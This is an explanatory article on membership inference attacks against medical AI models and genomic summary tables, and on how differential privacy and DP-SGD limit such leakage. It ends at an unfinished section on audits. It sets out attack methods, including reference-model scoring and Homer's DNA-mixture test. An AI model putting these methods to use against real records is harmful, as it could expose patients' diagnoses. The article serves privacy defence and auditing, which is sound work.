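# Training-data leakage from medical AI models and what differential privacy guarantees

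## What a trained model can reveal about the patients in its data

Hospitals, universities and companies train medical AI models on patient records such as X-rays, electrocardiograms, blood test results and doctors' notes. A trained model is a long list of numbers used to make predictions about new patients. These numbers depend on the training records, sometimes so strongly on a single record that an outsider can work out whether the developers used it. Researchers call an attempt to do this a membership inference attack. If all the patients in the training data have the same disease, correctly identifying someone as one of them reveals that person's diagnosis.

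The first practical demonstration came from genetics in 2008, when researchers used averages over a pool of DNA to detect a person's presence in it. Computer scientists later applied the idea to neural networks. Many of them now favour differential privacy as a defence, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training procedure produces.

### How training ties a model to its records

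A model that reads chest X-rays, for example, turns an image's pixel values into a probability of pneumonia by combining them with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Each item of its training data, called a record, is a single image with a label such as "pneumonia", and one patient may contribute many records. Training begins with more or less random weights. For each record, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 2.3 when p = 0.1. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, it averages the gradients of a batch of records before each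 step and goes through the whole dataset many times.

A very small model shows how a training step affects individual records. Each record is a list of numbers x, and the model's weights are a list w. The model's score for a record is w·x (each weight times the matching number, all added up), and its predicted probability of pneumonia is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). If the record's correct label is "pneumonia", the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)x, so a training step of size η adds η(1 − p)x to the weights. This raises the record's own score by η(1 − p)|x|². It changes the score of any other record x′ by η(1 − p)(x·x′), which is large if the two records resemble each other and close to zero if they have nothing in common.

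Each training step on a record raises the model's confidence in it, so the model usually ends up slightly more confident about that record than about a comparable one from outside the training data. The size of the difference depends on how unusual the record is. An ordinary pneumonia X-ray resembles thousands of others, and training on those raises its score whether or not it is in the dataset itself. If the model then trains on that X-ray, p is already near 1, so the factor 1 − p is small and the step adds little. Training on other records doesn't raise the score of an X-ray unlike all the rest, so if the model is confident about it, the most likely reason is that it was in the training data. This is called memorisation, which means that the output depends on one particular record and not on patterns that many records share.

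Real networks are far more complicated, but the difference in confidence remains. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used it to attack diagnostic models trained on seven clinical datasets, after taking steps to limit overfitting, the excessive fit to training data that makes such attacks easier. They also cite theoretical work on why careful training does not remove the effect. When a population contains a long tail of rare cases, a model may have to fit its few atypical records to do well on the next atypical patient. Knolle and colleagues conclude that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases.

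### The membership inference game

Researchers make the question precise with a game. A referee trains two models in the same way on datasets that are identical except that only one includes a certain target record. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of the models, then gives an attacker the target record and access to that model. The attacker has to say whether the model was trained on the record. An attacker who is right only half the time over many rounds is doing no better than guessing.

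The attacker already has a person's blood results or X-ray from another source, perhaps a stolen hospital file, and uses the model to learn whether that person was in a certain study.

*The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) uses a slightly different version of the game, in which the target is either a random member of the training data or a fresh draw from the same population. If the populations differed, an attacker could win by noticing that the record came from a different kind of hospital or scanner. The attacker's knowledge of the population also matters, because a confidence of 0.97 is hard to interpret without knowing what confidence a model trained without the record would give it. Attackers usually estimate this by training reference models on similar data, then compare how likely the observed confidence would be if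 the record were a member and if it were not.

The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. With black-box access, the attacker can query the model and see its outputs, but not its weights. Any user of an online diagnostic tool has this access, and the attack that Knolle and colleagues studied needs only a single prediction for the target record. With white-box access, the attacker sees either the final weights alone (the hidden-state setting) or, in the strongest form, every update made during training. Knolle and colleagues excluded white-box attackers as unrealistic for careful deployments, but acknowledged that such attackers pose the larger threat. White-box access is realistic in some cases, since anyone who downloads an openly published model has its weights.

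### Measuring an attack

An attack scores each record, and the attacker flags every record above some threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers summarize performance over all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

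A single AUC for a whole dataset can hide a high risk to a few patients. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the training set's members with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. Auditors therefore commonly report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as one in 10,000. That rate is still an average over records, and Knolle and colleagues argue for measuring each patient's risk separately.

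An attack's measured success rate is also only a lower limit on the leak, because a better attack may exist. Current attacks use about as many outside records as the model had training records, and use them mainly to set the threshold. For a noisy average of n records, Haghifam and colleagues prove that an attacker who does not know how the measurements vary together may need far more than n outside records, up to the order of n², to match one who knows the population fully. An attacker with that much data could succeed where the usual tests find little. The proof covers averages, not neural networks, so it shows that this gap is possible but not how large it is for a medical model.

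### When membership is a medical secret

Learning that a person's records were used to train a model can reveal a diagnosis if patients entered the dataset because of a condition. It reveals almost nothing about their health if the dataset covers everyone who visited a large general hospital. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy, a treatment that turns the immune system against tumours, will work for a patient. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so an attacker who has a person's blood results and detects their use in training learns that the person has cancer, even if a doctor could not have told this from the results. The same problem arises with a model trained on patients of one specialised clinic or on a study of a rare disease, the case Haghifam and colleagues mention. They add that attackers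 can use the knowledge that someone was in the training data as a step towards other attacks that reveal more about the person.

De-identification, a common safeguard, does little to stop membership attacks, which try to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data. It removes names and other identifiers from records before anyone uses them. This helps against a person who steals the dataset and tries to read it, though Knolle and colleagues note growing recognition that replacing names with codes does not prevent re-identification in large, detailed datasets. A membership attacker does not need the dataset. The attacker already has a named patient's record and compares its clinical content with the model's behaviour. De-identification has to leave that clinical content in the training data for the model to be useful.

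In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and send only model updates to a central server, which combines them. If each hospital computes a gradient on its own records and the server averages the gradients, weighted by the number of records, the result is the same gradient that the pooled records would have given. In many systems, each hospital takes several training steps before sending an update, so the match is no longer exact, but the final weights still depend on every record. An attacker can therefore target the finished model as if it had been trained on pooled records, and Knolle and colleagues state that federated learning offers no protection against the attacks they study. Federated learning can even widen access, since whoever runs the server sees the updates during training.

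### One person in a pool of DNA

This kind of leakage can happen without a neural network. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a method to help forensic laboratories decide whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample left by many people. The method uses places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter, called SNPs (or markers in this section). Most markers come in two variants, A and B. A person carries two copies of the genome, so their share of A at a marker is 0, 0.5 or 1. In a mixture of many people's DNA, the share falls somewhere between 0 and 1.

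The test compares three numbers at each marker: the person's share Y, the mixture's share M, and the share Pop in a reference population of similar ancestry. It computes

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|.

If 40% of the variants in the population are A, 41% of those in the mixture are A, and the person has two copies of A, then Y = 1 and D = 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01, which is weak evidence that the person is in the mixture. If the person had two copies of B instead, D would be −0.01, which is weak evidence against it. One marker isn't enough to tell, because the mixture may differ from the population by chance. Homer and colleagues therefore averaged D over all markers and divided by the standard error of that average, which shrinks as the number of markers grows.

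They first tested the method in simulations that mixed the genetic data of 10 to 1,000 people from a British study. With 50,000 markers, they could detect a person who contributed 0.1% of the mixture. They then mixed real DNA in the laboratory. In the most dilute pools, 41 or 47 people together supplied 5% of the DNA and 184 others supplied the rest, so each person in the smaller group contributed at most a few tenths of a percent. The test identified every contributor to the pools of more than 40 people, with no false positives. In the two-person mixtures, it also flagged relatives of the contributors.

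The result mattered beyond forensics because of genome-wide association studies, which compare genetic markers between people with a disease and people without it. These studies routinely published the share of each variant in each group, partly to keep individual data private. But the table of shares for the patient group can be analyzed like a DNA mixture. Homer and colleagues warned that anyone with a person's genetic data could use it to check whether that person had taken part.

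The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, removed the summary files of individual studies from the public part of its databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper's publication date. Researchers could still get the files but had to apply and promise the same confidentiality as for individual data (NIH, 2008). Elizabeth Nabel, who headed the agency's genetic oversight body, put the likelihood of an actual breach as "quite low" but wanted to be cautious, the Los Angeles Times reported in *DNA profiles blocked from public access*.

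### How small signals add up

A short calculation shows why averages over a thousand people can give one of them away. Suppose a study has n participants and publishes the average of d independent markers. Standardise each marker by subtracting the population average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that in the population it has mean 0 and variance 1. Call the target person's values x₁, …, x_d and the published averages a₁, …, a_d. The attacker computes the score

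S = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + x_d a_d.

If the person was not in the study, x and a have nothing to do with each other. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1/n, so S has mean 0 and standard deviation √(d/n). If the person was in the study, each average contains the person's own value divided by n. Each product then contains x²/n, which is 1/n on average, and the mean of S is d/n. The spread stays about the same. The distance between member and non-member, counted in standard deviations, is

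(d/n) ÷ √(d/n) = √(d/n).

With 1,000 people, the distance is 1 for 1,000 markers and √50, or about 7, for 50,000 markers. Under the bell-curve approximation, a distance of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of outsiders catches only about a quarter of the members. At a distance of 7, the AUC is 1.0 to six decimal places. Each published average is no more revealing with 50,000 markers than with 1,000, because each person still contributes only a thousandth of their value to it.

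Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, derived the same rule more carefully, using the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. They calculated that 50 markers per participant are enough to identify 99% of members while wrongly flagging one outsider in a million. Six per participant are enough to identify 80% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders.

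Biology and the attacker's knowledge both limit this test. Neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so the half a million that a chip reads are not all independent. Visscher and Hill estimate that the human genome has the equivalent of about 50,000 independent markers. For a study of 10,000 people, the distance is then at most √5, or about 2.2, and in their simulations the test caught 71% of members at a false-positive rate near 5%. The attacker also needs to know the population's shares. If those shares come from a reference sample no larger than the study, the attacker needs twice as many markers for the same power.

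The rule has influenced what researchers publish. *A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan*, which used data from customers of the DNA-testing service AncestryDNA, reported statistics for only a subset of its markers, on the grounds that the power to identify a participant grows with the square root of the ratio of markers to people.

Adding noise also weakens the signal. If the study adds to each average a random error with standard deviation ρ, the distance becomes √(d/(n + n²ρ²)). This matches the threshold given by Haghifam and colleagues, who found that an attack on noisy averages becomes possible once d reaches about n + n²ρ². For n = 1,000 people, d = 50,000 markers and ρ = 0.1, the distance drops from 7 to 2.1, but each published average becomes about three times less precise. Differential privacy builds on noise of this kind.

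### From summary tables to model weights

Homer's experiments could not show whether the attack works outside the laboratory, because they used the people who were not in a mixture as its reference population and so never tested anyone who belonged to neither group. Braun, Rowe and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute did so in *Needles in the Haystack* (2009), using data from a breast cancer study of 1,145 patients and 1,142 healthy women. They held back 100 patients and 100 healthy women as outsiders and applied Homer's test to summary data from the rest. With 50,000 markers, the test identified 96.3% of the participants but also flagged 21% of the outsiders, when its formula predicted 5%. With all 481,382 markers, it flagged 69% of the outsiders, because markers inherited together made the scores spread far more widely than the formula assumed. With 50,000 markers, it also flagged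 more than half of a group of Americans of European descent from a different collection.

Such error rates make a positive result unreliable when membership is unlikely to begin with. Suppose that one in 1,000 people whose genetic data an attacker holds took part in the study. At the error rates for 50,000 markers, the attacker would flag about one participant and 210 others for every 1,000 people tested. Braun and colleagues calculate that the attacker would have to be at least 66% sure of someone's membership beforehand for a positive result to raise that certainty to 90%.

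Part of the trouble comes from Homer's statistic rather than the data. In one of Visscher and Hill's simulations, with a study of 1,000 people and a reference sample of 100, Homer's statistic wrongly flagged 99.4% of non-members as members. Their own test wrongly flagged 6.5% and correctly identified 69% of members. Mismatched ancestry would cause errors in their test too.

Braun and colleagues also found that the original method worked very well when the attacker already knew that a woman had taken part and wanted to learn whether she was a patient or one of the healthy women. It put 2,083 of 2,087 participants in the right group. In this setting, the attacker can use a relative's DNA instead of hers. This is the more worrying medical case, because people may talk about taking part in a study without revealing their diagnosis.

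On 1 November 2018, ten years after removing them, NIH reopened the summary results of most studies to everyone (NIH, 2018). Two of its officials wrote in NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* that they knew of no reported case of anyone matching a person to a study in this way, apart from research meant to show that it could happen. NIH kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence alone, because a successful attacker has no reason to report anything. But an attacker also needs the person's genetic data, and the method produces false positives, as Braun and colleagues measured. Together, these points make a fair argument for reopening the results of most studies, and the exceptions cover those where membership reveals most about a person. In December 2025, NIH opened for comment a draft policy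 that lists genomic summary results among examples of data that typically should not need access controls (NIH, 2025).

NIH has been stricter about trained models. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on the agency's restricted genetic data, including the model's weights, as a derivative of those data. At least until NIH issues further guidance, researchers may share such a model only with collaborators who have approval for the same data, and they must give it up when the project ends. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked researchers how to limit leakage from these models without stifling their development.

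A table of averages and a model's weights are both large sets of numbers computed from a limited number of people, and information about each person adds up across those numbers. The similarity is closest during training, when each update is an average of gradients over a batch of records, with one number for every weight. The standard networks in Knolle and colleagues' audit have about 1.5 million weights. With a batch of 500 records, the formula for independent markers would put a member √3,000, or about 55, standard deviations away from a non-member. Gradients are nothing like independent markers, so the true distance is much smaller, but an attacker who sees the updates starts with far more numbers per person than Homer and colleagues had. An attacker with black-box access sees only the finished model's confidence values.

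## How differential privacy limits what an observer can learn

A membership attacker can succeed because training with a record produces slightly different models from training without it. Differential privacy is a property of the whole training procedure that limits this difference for every possible dataset and every possible result. The idea dates from 2006, when *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, described a trusted server that holds sensitive information and adds random noise to each answer it gives. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data could change the answer.

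### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they are otherwise the same. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as a training run. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any set of outcomes an observer might look for, such as all trained models that give a certain X-ray at least a 97% probability of pneumonia. The inequality limits how much adding that X-ray to the training data can raise the probability that training produces such a model. Because D and D′ can be swapped, it also limits how much adding the X-ray can lower that probability.

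The number ε is the privacy budget. One record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 2,981 at ε = 8. If ε and δ were both zero, each result would have the same probability whatever the data, so the model could not learn anything.

Some researchers call two datasets neighbours if replacing one record in the first produces the second. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding one, so a guarantee under this definition is typically twice as strong for the same ε, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025). Anyone comparing two privacy budgets has to check which definition each uses.

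A hospital that publishes the number of its patients with a rare disease can meet the definition by adding random noise to the count. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One patient changes the count by at most 1. If the count is 40 with a certain patient and 39 without, the density of the published count at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − 40|) in the first case and e^(−ε|y − 39|) in the second. The exponents differ by at most ε, so the ratio of the densities is at most e^ε, which satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The published count is off by about one patient on average at ε = 1, and by about ten at ε = 0.1.

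Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, cannot meet this definition with δ = 0, because the ratio of two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. Results that far out are very rare, and a small δ allows for them. *Our Data, Ourselves*, by Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, introduced δ, also in 2006. It has to be very small. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Near and Darais (2023), gives the extreme case of a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data unchanged. This procedure satisfies the definition once δ is larger than 1/n. For a dataset of 100,000 X-rays, that threshold is 10⁻⁵.

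### What ε means for a membership attacker

Let S be the set of models for which an attacker answers "member". If the training data included the target record, the probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate. If they did not, it is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The same inequality holds for the models on which the attacker answers "non-member", with the two datasets swapped. It says that 1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ, or, rearranged,

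true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false-positive rate).

Both limits apply to any attacker. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members. At ε = 8, e^ε times 0.1% is more than 100%, so only the rearranged limit restricts the attacker, who can identify up to 99.97% of members.

The definition also limits how much seeing the model can change an attacker's belief that someone's record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the probability of producing that model with the record to the probability without it. With δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with a 10% belief has odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a belief of 23%. At ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 to 9, or 99.7%.

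| ε | Most true positives at 0.1% false positives | Most true positives at 10% false positives | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Highest belief, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 27% | 23% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 96% | 69% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 75% |

All the figures assume δ = 0. The last column is for an attacker who checks the data of 1,000 people, only one of whom took part in a study. At ε = 1 a positive result is almost useless to this attacker, but at ε = 8 it could be right three times out of four.

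Developers often choose budgets around ε = 8 because stricter ones reduce accuracy too much. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the worst-case implications of such a budget "dubious", because e^8 is about 3,000. The figures in the table are upper limits, though, and a procedure with ε = 8 may leak far less than the definition permits, depending on how it adds noise.

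### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Publishing a count takes one dose of noise. Training a neural network uses the records thousands of times, once for every update. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), adds noise to each of these updates. It repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws a random batch. In the most common analysis, it includes each record independently with a fixed probability q, such as 1%, so the size of the batch varies.
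2. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. A longer gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
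5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It can't use the actual size, which depends on whether a given record is present.
6. A program called a privacy accountant adds the update to its running calculation of the budget spent.

Clipping affects unusual records most. In the small pneumonia model described earlier, the gradient was −(1 − p)x, which is large when the record has extreme values and the model gets it wrong. Without clipping, one such record could move the weights by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would be sure to hide its effect.

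Clipping also removes the advantage an attacker gains from a large number of published values. In the genetic studies, the distance between members and non-members grew with √d. In DP-SGD, C limits the length of a record's whole gradient, whether the model has 1.5 million weights or 50 million, so a bigger model doesn't make the record easier to detect. The total noise does grow with model size, because every weight receives its own random draw. Near and Darais note that simple models are much easier to train privately than complex ones, and that private training can approximately match ordinary training if there is enough data. The later section on chest X-rays reports how much accuracy is lost on medical images.

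### Adding up the leak over many updates

The leak from a whole training run can be calculated by hand if every batch contains the entire dataset (q = 1). Suppose the attacker sees every update and knows every record except the target. For each update, the attacker can calculate the clipped gradients of the other records and subtract them from the noisy sum. What remains is noise, plus the target's clipped gradient if the target was in the data. That gradient has length at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, so the attacker has to distinguish between two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart.

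After T updates, the attacker has T such readings, each with fresh noise. The target's gradient changes as the weights move, but it never exceeds C. Added together (in units of σC), the readings have a shift of at most T and a noise of √T × σ. Dividing one by the other gives a distance of

T/(√T × σ) = √T/σ.

With T = 100 updates and noise σ = 10, the distance is 1, the same as for a study of 1,000 people that publishes the averages of 1,000 markers. At this distance, the AUC is at most about 0.76, and an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% identifies at most about 9% of members. With 1,000 updates and the same noise, the distance is 3.2 and the AUC can reach 0.99. To bring the distance back to 1, the developer would have to raise σ to about 32.

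Researchers call this distance μ and the matching guarantee μ-Gaussian differential privacy. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains that, under this guarantee, a membership attack is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart.

A simpler rule for combining guarantees is to add up their values of ε. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses of the same data, each at ε = 0.1, have a combined ε of at most 1. For long training runs, this rule greatly overestimates ε. In the example with T = 100 and σ = 10, each update on its own satisfies ε ≈ 0.45 with δ = 10⁻⁷. Adding up 100 of them gives ε ≈ 45 with δ = 10⁻⁵, but an exact calculation for the whole run gives ε ≈ 4.4 at the same δ. The simple rule assumes that every update leaks as much as it can, but the noise in many updates gives the attacker evidence for the wrong conclusion.

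Random batches reduce the leak further. If each batch includes each record with probability q, most updates contain no trace of the target, and the attacker doesn't know which ones do. The evidence from each update shrinks by a factor of about q. For a small q and many updates, the distance is roughly

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

With q = 1%, T = 10,000 and σ = 1, this comes to about 1.3. With full batches and the same σ, it would be 100. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the same noise distorts the sum of a small batch more than the sum of the whole dataset. When σ is large, the formula is close to q√T/σ, which is what full batches would give with noise 1/q times as large. The real benefit of random sampling is that it saves computing time, since training on batches of 1% of the data can protect a record nearly as well as training on the full dataset at the same ratio of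 noise to signal.

This holds only if the program draws its batches as the calculation assumes. Many training programs shuffle the dataset and work through it in consecutive batches, which is faster but uses each record exactly once per pass. Annamalai and colleagues point out that researchers still lack tight privacy analyses for shuffling, so a budget calculated for independent sampling does not automatically apply to it.

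According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), developers usually fix ε first, derive a rough noise level for each training step from it, and then use a numerical accountant to compute the exact privacy budget used during training. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers with upper limits on ε of 1, 3, 6 and 9. They clipped the gradient of each X-ray, so each budget describes the protection of one X-ray, and a patient with several X-rays in the data has weaker protection.

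For each run, they kept the version of the model that did best on a separate set of validation images and reported the privacy budget used up to that point. This can understate the privacy loss, because the developer has to compare that version with later ones to know it was the best, and the later ones also learned from the training records. If training continued past the chosen version, a strict count would include the later updates.

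### Why the accounting assumes a powerful attacker

The calculation above assumed that the attacker had every update and every other patient's record. Standard accounting for DP-SGD makes the same assumption, although very few real attackers have either.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Adding up the evidence from each update is straightforward, but Annamalai and colleagues explain that theorists have only limited means of proving how much less an attacker learns from the final weights alone (the hidden-state setting). Modi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which hiding the intermediate models improves privacy significantly in some scenarios, and add that developers can often do this by not publishing them. Audits have come close to the proven limit in several settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model, so the true leak may not usually be much smaller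 than the calculated one.

Assuming that the attacker knows every other record also makes the guarantee much more useful. Such an attacker can do anything a less informed one can, by ignoring the extra information, so a limit on the strongest attacker also limits all the weaker ones, including those who use methods that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee therefore holds against the attacker with a great deal of outside data whom Haghifam and colleagues considered. It even covers an attacker who inserted some of the other records, as Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*.

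The guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the model, such as compressing its weights, using it to generate artificial patients, or combining its predictions with a stolen hospital file. Each outcome of that work corresponds to a set of trained models that could have led to it. The definition applies to every set of models, so it already limits how much one record can change the probability of that outcome. Later processing cannot raise ε unless it uses the training records again.

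Differential privacy does not protect against someone who can open the hospital's database, or against a server in a federated system that receives updates from hospitals before anyone has added noise. It also does not prevent an observer from drawing conclusions about a patient that they could reach without that patient's record.

### From ε to the risks that regulators ask about

Data-protection rules rarely mention membership tests or ε. Guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization and the European Medicines Agency deal with more familiar risks, such as re-identifying a person or inferring something about them. Kulynych and colleagues, two of whom work at Lausanne University Hospital, set out to translate one into the other. They consider three kinds of attack:

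- Singling out means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset, such as the only Colombian woman over 60 who speaks fluent Mandarin. It is a necessary step towards re-identification.
- Attribute inference means working out something unknown about a person, such as their HIV status.
- Reconstruction means rebuilding a whole record, or a good approximation of it, from the model.

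Their starting point is a curve f. For each false-positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false-negative rate (the share of members missed) that any membership attacker could achieve. The highest possible true-positive rate is then 1 − f(α). They prove that for all three attacks

success rate ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

where the baseline is the success rate of the best guess that an attacker could make without the model.

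Any attack that guesses a patient's record can be turned into a membership test that answers "member" whenever the guess matches the target. If the target was not in the training data, the guess can match only by luck, so the test's false-positive rate is no higher than the baseline. If the target was in the data, the test's true-positive rate is the attack's success rate. A limit on membership tests therefore limits the attack too. The full proof averages over all the records the target could have been. The limit still holds on average because the curve showing the highest true-positive rate allowed at each false-positive rate is concave.

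For the training run with distance μ = 1, an attacker with a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing a record blindly succeeds at most 0.33% of the time after seeing every update. An attacker who starts with a 10% chance succeeds at most 39% of the time. The largest possible gain is 38 percentage points, for an attacker whose chance rises from 31% to 69%.

These limits are far lower than ε suggests. The same run has ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a membership attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right, the usual formula for maximum accuracy, (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), gives 98.8%, but the actual maximum is 69%. The formula gives a valid but loose bound because it has to hold for every procedure with that ε and δ, including some that leak much more than DP-SGD. The full curve distinguishes between these procedures, while a single pair of ε and δ values does not. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful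 in Synthetic Data* (2026), an account of work by SYNTHIA, a European project on artificial health data, mentions a case with Gaussian noise in which the standard conversion gives a risk of 99% and the curve gives 26%.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau published with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the standard analysis, the limit on an attacker's gain over the baseline when inferring an attribute is more than 99 percentage points. A more careful older method lowers this limit to 73 points, and theirs lowers it to 52. They also fine-tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of texts while limiting any attack's gain to 15 points. Their calculation met this limit with less noise than the older one required, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

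One of their examples is less reassuring than it looks. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they calculate that the census results allow a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points. Their definition of attribute inference measures this gain against the best blind guess, which for such a rare disease is "healthy" and is right 99.99% of the time. Even an attack on unprotected data could gain at most 0.01 points. The measure hides the risk to the few people who have the disease, much as an AUC can hide the risk to a few patients in a dataset. Those people would want to know how often an attacker could correctly pick them out at a low rate of false alarms. The same kind of curve can give an upper limit on this too, if the developer calculates it for replacing a healthy person's record with a sick person's.

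Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that developers could abuse the choice of baseline. A developer who assumes an attacker with little prior knowledge will report a small risk and may overstate the protection. Kulynych and colleagues distinguish between a "marketer", who targets no one in particular and guesses from how common HIV is in the population, and a "journalist", who first looks up a specific person's demographic details. For a model that anyone can download, they recommend using the worst case over all baselines, which needs no assumption about the attacker's knowledge.

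### Judging a stated guarantee

A hospital needs to know much more about a medical model's privacy guarantee than "differential privacy with ε = 8". The NIST guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help with this, and they arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. In the draft, ε is at the top, and just below it is the unit of privacy, meaning what exactly the guarantee protects. Further down are the correctness of the algorithm, the security of the system, the assumptions about whom to trust, and the way the organisation collected the data. The final version was completed in March 2025, and NIST says the changes from the draft made the language more precise.

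The draft reports a consensus that values of ε up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. It notes that many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, that experiments show values at the upper end do not always protect people in practice, and that the effect depends heavily on the situation. It calls the choice of ε an open question. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* disagrees, arguing that private machine learning is now mature enough to offer sufficient guidance, and that presenting ε as an obstacle can harm people by discouraging the use of differential privacy. This is a fair point about developers who would otherwise use no protection, but a hospital that knows only ε still can't tell how much protection it gets, since a procedure with ε = 4.4 may hold an attacker to 69% accuracy or allow almost 99%. *Ted is writing things* recommends reporting μ instead,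 which describes the whole curve for many of the methods used in machine learning.

A value of ε also means little without its δ. In the draft's example, a single procedure has ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. The protection is identical, but a developer who reports only the smaller ε makes the procedure look three times as strict. Near and Darais suggest a δ of 10⁻⁵ for most comparisons. For a procedure with Gaussian noise, choosing δ only selects one of the many (ε, δ) pairs that describe the same protection, and the procedure cannot fail by publishing one random person's record. Near and Darais still ask developers to publish the original parameters so that others can convert them.

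According to the draft, the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε. If a hospital promises ε = 1 for each visit, a patient with 30 visits could still be easy to detect. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data together by default.

A hospital's other decisions can also undermine a good privacy guarantee. If it publishes exact statistics about its patients alongside a private model, the model's noise doesn't protect the people in those statistics. The guarantee also doesn't protect patients whose records are stolen. The draft's examples come from coffee sales, but both problems apply to medicine because hospitals keep records for care long after a model has finished training.

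Finally, the software has to do what the proof assumes. Annamalai and colleagues describe errors in implementations of DP-SGD and in tools that generate artificial data. For one well-known technique for answering a series of questions privately, researchers found that most published versions were not differentially private at all. Some errors are hard to see in the code, such as those caused by how computers round the random numbers they add as noise. Near and Darais strongly recommend well-tested libraries over home-made programs. Auditors also attack trained models to check whether the leakage stays within the stated privacy budget.

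## Audits by an adversary who sees every training step

A privacy proof sets an upper limit on how much a training procedure can leak. In a privacy audit, researchers attack the procedure to find a lower limit on the leakage, expressed as a value of ε. If this lower limit exceeds the ε a developer has stated, the stated guarantee is false. If the two limits nearly meet, a better proof could lower the upper limit only slightly. A wide gap could mean either that the procedure leaks less than the proof allows or that the auditor's attack was weak.

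### From an attack to a lower limit on ε

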